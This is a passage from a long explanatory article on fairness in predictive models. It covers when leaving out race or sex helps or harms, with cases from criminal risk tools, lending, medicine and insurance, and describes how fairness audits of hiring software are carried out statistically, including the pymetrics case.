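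Hiding the attribute does not add any patients from group B, and adding them would not fully solve the problem. With equal numbers from each group, the score would be 40%, which is wrong by 20 points for everyone. The model needs the group as an input, or another input that explains why the reading means different things. But if the reading means the same thing in both groups, the model can learn the pattern from group A, and a shortage of records from group B does much less harm.

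### Telling the faults apart

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared these faults by introducing them into seven datasets. They left the protected attribute out of the inputs, developed the models on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered data. In some tests they removed members of the disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative.

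The table gives four of their eight comparisons. The gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies. Proxy strength is how well the inputs predict the protected attribute, again on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Prediction and attribute | Gap, unaltered | Gap, group removed | Gap, 20% of positives changed | Gap, all positives changed | Proxy strength |
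|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Disease in chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin tumors in photographs, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Employment, by race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing the group entirely widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons. Changing a fifth of the group's positive labels did so in four, and changing all of them did so in six. The other two comparisons had the weakest proxies, as the formula for biased evaluators predicts.

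This affects which repair is worth trying. Removing the strongest proxy made the income model much fairer between married and unmarried people, but hardly changed the employment model, whose proxies were weak. Collecting more records from a disadvantaged group may not help if the labels are biased. When a fifth of the positive labels were changed, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating this as a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labeled records first for testing, and comparing several possible targets before choosing one.

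Label bias is the hardest of these faults to detect, because a test that uses the same biased labels will not reveal it. Statistics from the data alone may also fail to distinguish biased labels from real differences between groups. The health-care researchers could find the problem because they had medical records as well as costs, and the tax researchers could because the IRS had selected some returns at random. Where no second source exists, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, it can show which inputs make the predictions worse.

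## When does leaving the attribute out do harm, and when is it the better choice?

A model that leaves out the protected attribute can predict risk inaccurately even when its target is sound and it has plenty of records from every group. This happens when the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, because the model assigns everyone with those inputs the average risk across groups.

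Suppose 100 people on probation have identical files. Eighty are men, half of whom will reoffend, and 20 are women, 30% of whom will. Since 46 of the 100 will reoffend, a model that doesn't use sex gives everyone a score of 46%, which is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women. The two errors cancel out when weighted by group size (80 × 4 = 20 × 16), so the smaller group gets the larger error, and a test that pools men and women won't detect either one. If the probation service closely supervises everyone who scores above 40%, it will supervise the women too, although their actual risk is 30%.

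### Reoffending scores that ignore sex

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that among defendants there who scored seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. These women reoffended about as often as men who scored five, and a similar difference appeared across the whole range. A court that detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore detain some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. If it took sex into account, it could detain fewer people without any loss of public safety.

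US probation officers use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), to decide which people under supervision need intensive services. It omits both sex and race. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested it on 14,310 people, in a study summarized in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. Among people it rated "moderate" risk, 37% of women and 52% of men reoffended. At any given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be rearrested, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

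Leaving out race caused no such error. A separate study of 34,794 people found that a given PCRA score meant essentially the same probability of arrest for Black and White people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018). The tool does use age, but it still overestimates the risk of older people and underestimates that of younger ones, because including an attribute corrects a score only if the model gives it the right weight.

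Results for one tool may not hold for another. Federal prisons use PATTERN, which has separate scales for men and women but not for different races. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) examined 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. PATTERN's general scales overpredicted risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to White people. This can affect how long someone stays in prison. For every 30 days of approved programs, eligible prisoners in the lower risk categories can earn 15 days of credit toward early release, while other eligible prisoners earn 10.

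### *State v. Loomis*

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in a risk score. A judge had cited a high COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison, according to MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016). Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, partly because it took his sex into account.

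The court rejected this argument in its opinion (reproduced in California Courts, 2024). Both sides appeared to accept that men reoffend more often than women on average. The court reasoned that a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both sexes, and that using sex to improve accuracy served defendants as well as the courts. It also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

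Loomis answered the point about accuracy by citing *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had statistics on young men's drinking, but the US Supreme Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups justify the law. That case concerned equal protection, a constitutional claim Loomis had not made, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether the same reasoning applied to COMPAS. It did rule that a score may not determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, and that reports containing a score must warn judges about its weaknesses.

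The court also never established how COMPAS used sex, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis thought the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the tool asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same sex. These methods could have opposite effects. If women tend to have lower raw scores, a woman whose raw score is average for men will rank high among women. A judge who took her rank as a measure of absolute risk would overestimate her risk, which is the error the court wanted to avoid.

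### Loans that were too cheap or too expensive

The lending platform that Coots and colleagues audited used neither race nor sex, yet it earned more on loans to women than on loans to men, and less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to other racial groups. They compared returns because default rates can differ between groups even when a lender treats everyone correctly.

One possible explanation for the gaps was that men and Black borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers. The researchers used 125,345 later applications to simulate what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained.

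The more likely cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same inputs. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Their second model, which also used borrowers' estimated race and sex, was calibrated for every group.

| Group | Blind model's estimate of risk | Change in approval rate if the model used race and sex | Change in average interest rate |
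|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Too low | Down 3 points | Up 0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About right | Up about 1 point | Little change |
| Women | Slightly too high | Up 1.5 points | Little change |
| Men | About right | Down 0.5 points | Up 0.3 points |

Using both attributes would therefore have corrected the errors, but Black borrowers would have received fewer and more expensive loans. It would also have broken US lending law, which forbids basing credit decisions on race or sex.

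The evidence that the platform's own model made the same errors is indirect but fairly good. Among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The study covers one lender and tests only loan pricing, so it would not detect a lender that unfairly refused some applicants and treated the rest well.

It is also unclear why Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with similar files. Coots and colleagues suggest that people may differ in whether they have friends or relatives who can help them through a bad month. If so, the blind model in effect spread the cost of that disadvantage over all borrowers. Someone could reasonably prefer that to charging Black borrowers more, even though it makes the prices less accurate. A similar defense of overcharging women is harder to find.

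### Predictions that help a disadvantaged group

In lending, a more accurate model would have hurt the racial group that the law most aims to protect, but in other settings it can help. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, studied college admissions and found that including race in the prediction could increase both equity and efficiency. They argue that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions, for example by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the predictions themselves.

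Suppose a college has decided how many Black students to admit and wants those most likely to get good grades. A model that excludes race gives some inputs extra weight because they carry information about race. That extra weight distorts comparisons among Black applicants, so the model ranks them less accurately. With a model that includes race, the college can admit a stronger group of Black students without admitting fewer of them. The argument depends on the college being free to use race in its decisions, a freedom the US Supreme Court largely ended in 2023.

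Medicine is a clearer case, because most patients want an accurate prediction. In 2023, Khor and colleagues compared models that predicted whether colorectal cancer would return in 4,230 patients in Southern California. Such models can help doctors decide whom to monitor closely, so the dangerous mistake is to miss a recurrence. The model without race or ethnicity missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among White patients. Adding race and ethnicity lowered the rate for Hispanic patients to 9.2% but raised it for White patients to 7.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few recurrences. More elaborate versions, such as a separate model for each group, were no fairer, probably because the groups were too small.

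### Equally accurate models can make different decisions

In the cases discussed so far, leaving out the attribute has made predictions worse for at least one group. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that leaving it out often barely lowers overall accuracy and can make decisions much more equal. Model multiplicity means that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data but treat the same individual differently.

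The reason is that some decisions are close calls. Imagine 1,000 applicants who each have a 51% chance of succeeding in a job. On average, an employer who accepts them all is right 510 times, and one who rejects them all is right 490 times. Reversing all 1,000 decisions therefore reduces the number of correct ones by only 20. In general, if p is a person's chance of success, reversing the better decision about them reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 2|p − 0.5|.

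This limits how far two models can differ. Suppose everyone's chance of success differs from 50% by more than c. A model whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible can then disagree with the best model about at most ε/(2c) of all people. If ε is 1% and c is 5 percentage points, the limit is 10% of people. If most of those people belong to one group, the choice between two similarly accurate models can greatly change that group's selection rate.

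Höltgen and Oliver also show how including an attribute can exaggerate a difference between groups. Logistic regression, a common and simple type of model, adds up points for each input and converts the total into a probability. If the model includes sex, it typically adds or subtracts the same number of points for every woman. This has little effect on probabilities near 0% or 100% and the largest effect near 50%, where many decisions set their thresholds. For example, the same number of points could separate a man at 95% from an otherwise identical woman at 90%, or a man at 68% from a woman at 50%.

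They illustrate this with New York census data, by predicting whether people earn at least $50,000 a year.

| Model and inputs | Education men need for a positive prediction | Education women need | Men with a positive prediction | Women with a positive prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, education and sex | Associate's degree | Master's degree | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
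| Logistic regression, education only | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |
| Decision trees, education and sex | Bachelor's degree | Master's degree | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |

Removing sex from the logistic regression lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and changed a 26.5-point gap favoring men into a 6-point gap favoring women. The last row shows that the type of model was part of the problem. Decision trees, which can let the effect of sex vary by level of education, produced a gap of 17.7 points from the same inputs.

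The main experiments used much larger sets of inputs. Höltgen and Oliver trained models on two US census datasets with more than a million people each, and on records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers. Excluding a protected attribute reduced the difference in selection rates by 15% to 80% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1%. In the census data, excluding race reduced the difference by around 20%.

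Austria's employment service developed a model to sort job seekers by their prospects, with the most expensive training reserved for those in the middle. The model subtracted points for being a woman. It also subtracted points for caring for others, but only from women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest group, which was not eligible for the training. Officials defended this as reflecting real chances in the labor market. After years of controversy, the system had still not gone into use by 2025.

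Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they built something similar from the Swiss records. A decision-tree model that used sex put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the lowest group. When sex was left out, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%. The two models ranked people by risk almost equally well, scoring 0.700 and 0.697 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

This is good evidence that developers shouldn't include a protected attribute merely because they assume it will make a model more accurate. It is weaker evidence that exclusion is harmless, because overall accuracy is an average and can hide an error that affects one group. In the loan study, adding race and sex improved the model's ranking of borrowers only from 0.665 to 0.667, yet it would have cut Black approvals by three points. Höltgen and Oliver measure fairness by the difference in selection rates, while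 Coots and colleagues measure it by whether people with the same risk pay the same price. They found much the same thing and disagree mainly about which difference matters. Höltgen and Oliver themselves warn against excluding attributes by default and recommend testing models with and without them.

### Race in kidney and lung equations

Doctors have removed race from some widely used medical formulas, including one that estimates kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A standard version from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine at the same measured level of kidney function.

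The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the adjustment would have had an estimate of 20.9 with it, and could not have started building up time until their kidneys got worse.

In 2021, Inker and colleagues published a replacement that does not use race. They compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation had typically overestimated Black patients' function by 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 units and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. So the new equation was no more accurate for Black patients and was less accurate for everyone else. But its errors made Black patients eligible for care earlier,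 whereas the old equation's errors had delayed their eligibility. A third equation also left out race but added a second blood marker, cystatin C, and had smaller differences between groups. The added marker provided much of the correction that race was supposed to provide.

From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to credit Black patients with waiting time they had lost because of the old adjustment. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit, averaging about two years each.

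Lung tests used to compare patients with others of the same race, which set a lower standard of normal lung function for Black people. In 2024, Diao and colleagues estimated what would happen if US doctors switched to equations that ignored race. Diagnoses of one broad kind of lung impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, which is another example of model multiplicity. A diagnosis can lead to treatment or compensation, but it can also disqualify someone from a job or make a surgeon less willing to operate.

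### The objection to classifying people at all

Some people would object to using race or sex even if it made every prediction more accurate. A man who gets a higher risk score because other men reoffend is penalized for what they did. He can't change his sex, and he may have nothing else in common with them. The objection is stronger for race, because governments have often used racial classification to deny people their rights. Under US constitutional law, courts treat government decisions based on race as inherently suspect. Racial categories are also crude. Höltgen and Oliver call them an oversimplification and say researchers should avoid them where possible. A medical formula that uses race can also lead doctors to think that a difference is biological when its causes are social.

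The usual reply is that every prediction generalizes from other people. A score based on past arrests also depends on what others with similar records did. The Wisconsin court acknowledged this when it warned that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Leaving out sex does not free a woman from generalizations either, since the blind score in the probation example was based mostly on the behavior of men.

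I think this reply shows that accuracy can't be the whole of the objection, but it doesn't defeat it.

Race and sex differ from past arrests because people do not choose them and because laws long used them to hold people back. These reasons for leaving them out matter most when the decision is a punishment and least when a patient wants to know whether a cancer will return.

European law gives the objection great weight in insurance. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women but let countries exempt insurers that had statistics to justify different prices. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down. The court held that an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. It did not deny that women live longer on average. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have had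 to offer men and women the same prices on new contracts.

The ruling shifted costs between the sexes. Young women now help pay for young men's car accidents, and men receive smaller annuity payments than they would if insurers could account for their shorter life expectancy. Insurers can still use a factor that correlates with sex, such as a car's engine size, if it affects risk in its own right. Insurance is partly meant to share costs, so the loss of accuracy is easier to accept here than in prison sentencing.

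### How to tell the cases apart

A developer can start by training the model with and without the attribute, then checking whether each version is calibrated for every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) recommends this check whichever version the developer uses. If the version without the attribute is calibrated, as the PCRA was for race, the developer can leave the attribute out.

If the blind model is miscalibrated, the next step is to check whether the target itself is biased. A model trained on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers would look miscalibrated without race, and adding race would improve its calibration by reproducing their prejudice in full. Arrest records pose the same problem because race could help a model predict policing instead of behavior, although arrests for violent crime are probably a better guide to behavior than arrests for minor offenses. The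 calibration check cannot detect this bias because it relies on the same records.

If the target is sound, the developer can look for a direct measure of whatever the attribute stands in for. Cystatin C partly served this purpose for race. Another possible compromise is to use the attribute only in training.

Sometimes groups differ in a way that no other input captures. The choice then depends on whom the errors of a model without the attribute would hurt, and how badly. The case for using sex is strong if leaving it out means detaining women for a risk they do not pose, but much weaker if leaving it out only spreads the cost of insurance or gives job training to more women.

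Even within the same model, excluding one attribute can do harm while excluding another is the better choice. On the loan platform, excluding sex made women pay too much, while excluding race gave Black borrowers cheaper credit than their risk alone would justify. A lender free to choose might reasonably include sex and leave out race, but US law requires it to exclude both.

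## How is a fairness audit carried out?

A full fairness audit starts with deciding what to test and continues for as long as the system is in use. Training a model with and without a protected attribute, and checking how each version treats each group, is one part of it.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage procedure for companies that want to audit their own AI products before launch. Later auditors have built on it. Each stage produces documents, a practice borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where firms keep detailed records of how they design and check their products.

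| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Interview the people who built it and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather records about the data and the model, and fill in missing ones | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
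| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and decide what to change | Plan for fixes, design history, summary report |

A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups.

This framework lets the auditor choose the statistics, but New York City's current rules for auditing hiring software specify them. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), each audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. It must also report how many applicants were left out because their group was unknown. The rules do not set a passing score.

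### Deciding what to test

Suppose an employer uses a vendor's model to screen applicants for two jobs. The model passes or fails each applicant, and recruiters read only the applications that pass. The auditor first defines the decision being audited, which here is whether an applicant passes the screen, not whether they get the job. This decision affects everyone who applied. The auditor also records the threshold for passing and what recruiters do with the result, because employers often use the same tool differently.

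The next step is to list the possible harms. Legal harms depend on which attributes the law protects in this setting, and practical harms depend on what each kind of mistake does to people. Raji and colleagues compare two imaginary products. One screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can leave a child in danger. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The stakes are much lower, but the booth may still not work for autistic people or people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less common.

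Raji and colleagues recommend using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering, to decide which harms to test for first. The audit team lists the ways a product could fail, then ranks them by likelihood and severity.

Before seeing any results, the auditor should also write down which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap would require action. Otherwise it is easy to keep trying different data or models until the numbers look good. Gerchick and colleagues mention this risk, which other researchers have called "discrimination-hacking".

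### Who audits, and what they can see

Audits differ in who carries them out.

| Kind of audit | Who does it | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The company's own staff | Everything, even before launch | The auditors share the company's interests |
| Commissioned | Outsiders whom the company hires or invites | Whatever the contract allows | The company helps decide what to examine |
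| Independent | Outsiders whom the company does not control | Often only the system's outputs | Usually happens after people have been affected |

Internal auditors can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it, but Raji and colleagues warn that internal audits can turn into reputation management. Commissioned audits have a similar problem. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

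An auditor who can see only a system's outputs can still learn a lot by choosing the inputs carefully. The Facebook experiments worked this way, though they could not show how the algorithm produced the skew. To learn how a system has treated its real applicants, the auditor also needs their results.

An auditor can use records of past decisions that list each applicant's group, job and result to calculate selection rates for the people who actually applied. If the records also include later outcomes, such as job performance or loan repayment, the auditor can check error rates and calibration.

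An auditor with access to the model, its code and its training data can confirm which inputs it uses, look for proxies, and retrain it with a different target. But without records of the model's use, the auditor has to guess what kinds of people will apply.

Financial auditors went through something similar. When companies automated their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". Raji and colleagues explain that pressure on auditors to examine the systems directly grew in the 1970s, after a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law against corrupt practices.

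### Checking the inputs, the target and the group data

For each input, the auditor asks why the model needs it and whether it could act as a proxy. For the target, the auditor asks how the recorded value could differ from what the employer wants to know. If the screening model learns to pick out people who resemble current staff, for example, the auditor needs to find out how the employer chose those staff. This review produces a list of suspect inputs and a list of other targets to try. It would have revealed that the hospital algorithm used cost as a stand-in for illness.

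The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Many employers ask applicants, but some applicants don't answer. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose n people are known to belong to a group, s of them passed, and x other applicants did not give their race. The group's true selection rate must then satisfy

s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

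The lower limit on a group's pass rate assumes that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to it and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and passed. If 30 of 100 applicants known to be Black passed and another 50 applicants gave no race, the true pass rate for Black applicants could be between 20% and 53%. If White applicants passed at 50%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.4, or Black applicants could be at no disadvantage.

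These limits are extreme, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the impact ratios in the published New York audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

### Is the gap large, and could it be chance?

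In hiring, US auditors usually judge the size of a gap by the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines adopted in 1978. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a substantial disparity in selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

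The guidelines' future is uncertain. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind much of its own version, with a final rule projected for November 2026. The ratio is a convenient measure regardless of its legal status.

A ratio can't show whether a gap is just luck. If 20 of 40 White applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.6, but two more Black applicants passing would have closed the gap completely. Auditors therefore also use a significance test, commonly the two-sample z-test:

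z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The bottom of the fraction measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the groups had the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time by chance.

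In the first of the employer's two jobs, 200 of 400 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants pass the screen. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is again 0.6. Overall, 230 of 500 people pass, so p is 0.46, and

z = (0.30 − 0.50) / √[0.46 × 0.54 × (1/100 + 1/400)] ≈ −3.6

A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 times. With the same rates but only 10 Black and 40 White applicants, z would be about −1.1, which is not statistically significant.

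The test can also flag small gaps as significant when the sample is large. If 50% of 10,000 White applicants and 48% of 10,000 Black applicants passed, z would be about −2.8, even though the ratio would be 0.96. Auditors often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z, so that they flag only large gaps that are unlikely to be due to chance.

A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that a system is fair. For example, if 20 of 40 White applicants pass, the test would detect a disadvantage among 10 Black applicants only if at most one of them passed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes that auditors calculate the smallest gap their data could detect and treat any smaller gap as unknown. This matters most for groups defined by several attributes, such as older Black women, because their samples are much smaller.

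### Why pooled results can hide a problem

The employer's second job attracts mostly Black applicants, and they do slightly better than White applicants.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 | −3.6 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Both jobs | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 |

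An auditor who combines the results for the two jobs will miss the problem. Compared with a pass rate of 50%, 20 fewer Black applicants pass for job 1 and 20 more pass for job 2. These differences cancel out in the total, but Black applicants for job 1 are still at a disadvantage.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose 80% of applicants from every group pass for one job and 20% pass for another. If 400 White and 100 Black people apply for the first, and the numbers are reversed for the second, the pooled rates are 68% for White applicants and 32% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.47, although both groups pass at the same rate within each job.

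The federal guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job, which avoids both errors. New York's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, including data from different kinds of jobs.

Testing each job separately produces more false alarms, because there are more tests. If two groups were treated alike in all 1,000 jobs, about 25 jobs would still show a significant disadvantage for one particular group. One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor ranks the m results from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance), finds the last result whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank, and counts that result and every result ranked before it as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less.

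### From a gap to a decision

After finding a gap that is probably real, an auditor looks for its cause. One approach is to compare people from different groups with the same relevant qualifications. If the gap disappears, differences in qualifications may explain it, provided that those qualifications matter for the job and the employer measures them fairly.

Another approach, described by Ferrara, is to calculate how much each input raised or lowered each person's score, then train a second model to guess people's groups from these contributions alone. If the guesses are better than chance, Ferrara counts the original model as treating the groups differently. This method can expose biases that cancel out in the overall selection rates, but the standard is very strict. A lending model that uses income would probably fail it wherever income differs by race, so a positive result is better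 treated as a reason to investigate than as proof that the model is unfair.

The auditor then looks for a less discriminatory alternative. For the screening model, this could mean retraining it without a suspect input, choosing a different target or moving the threshold.

Someone with authority over the product must then decide whether to release, change or abandon it. In Raji and colleagues' examples, the company retrains the smile detector on more varied data and could then launch it, but may cancel the child abuse screening tool. They recommend keeping a file that records each important decision and the reasons for it. They also admit that there are no settled standards for how close to equal the results must be.

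A useful published report gives the number of people in each group, the selection rates, the time period, the version of the system, how much data was missing and what the auditor did not examine. A reader who has only a ratio can't repeat the significance test or tell whether the auditor pooled several jobs.

Monitoring repeats the measurements on real applicants, who may differ from those in the test data and may change over time. Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring software, told Smith (*Q&A*, 2026) that employers should let a random sample of applicants through the first screen regardless of their scores, to learn how people they would otherwise have rejected perform.

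### An audit that pymetrics passed

The case of the vendor pymetrics shows how much an audit's result can depend on its scope. Instead of reviewing résumés, pymetrics screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's staff in that role, typically 50 to 100 high performers, from other people who have played the games. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said that it proactively removes bias from each of its algorithms.

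The company tested each model on a reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. It searched for a version of the model with impact ratios above 0.8, and if it found none, it did not release a model.

In 2020, pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this process. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how the researchers tried to stay independent. The university received the full payment as a grant before they delivered their findings. They did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they could publish negative results after giving it 30 days to fix any problems. In return, they agreed not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

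The researchers studied the code for seven completed models and the full data for one of them. Race and sex were not inputs, and the code calculated impact ratios correctly. The researchers then simulated a dishonest employer by feeding the software manipulated data about current staff, but could not get a biased model past the fairness check. However, they found that a pymetrics data scientist could release a model without testing it. The company's safeguard against this was a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed.

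Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, though the paper states that these four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The researchers also recognized that past players might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. The company said it dealt with this by repeating its tests on real applicants after releasing a model, but the audit did not cover those later tests.

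### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined what happened to real applicants, using pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications from December 2018 to December 2022. About 3.4 million people applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. For the average position, pymetrics' models recommended 58% of applicants. The researchers treated the others as rejected, because recruiters were unlikely to consider them.

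They first pooled all the positions, as pymetrics' own researchers had done in an earlier analysis, and found no group with an impact ratio below 0.8. Then they tested each position separately. A position counted as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
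|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

About one in ten of the positions tested had adverse impact on Black applicants, but these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. They tended to have many applicants, which also makes a gap easier for the test to detect. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

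Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. Among 48 computing and mathematical positions, for example, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, yet eight had adverse impact. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 1.75% of positions and men in 0.1%.

The correction for multiple tests considerably lowered the number of positions found to have adverse impact on Black applicants, which would otherwise have been 136, or 17.6%. Bommasani and colleagues use the corrected figure as their main result, but point out that the uncorrected one may matter just as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

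The weakest part of the data is race, which was missing for about 60% of applicants. Some employers did not let pymetrics collect it. The researchers did not guess the missing values and excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. They expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, since some affected people and positions went uncounted. That is reasonable for the totals, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if the people who gave their race did better or worse than those who did not.

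It is unclear why models that passed the company's tests later produced these gaps. A likely reason is that the people who applied for a given job differed from the reference group. Bana guesses that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and a person who has lived in poverty may have learned to be more cautious. The models also learn from employers' current staff, who may not be very diverse. The study has no direct evidence for either explanation.

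The study also doesn't show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well people would have done the jobs, so an employer might be able to justify a gap. They could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, or exactly how recruiters used the recommendations. Many applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. The study does show that the pooled figures were a poor guide to how the models treated applicants for particular jobs. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

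### Rejection by every employer

An audit of one position also can't show what happens to someone who repeatedly applies for jobs screened by the same vendor's models. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics reused their results when they applied elsewhere. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model.

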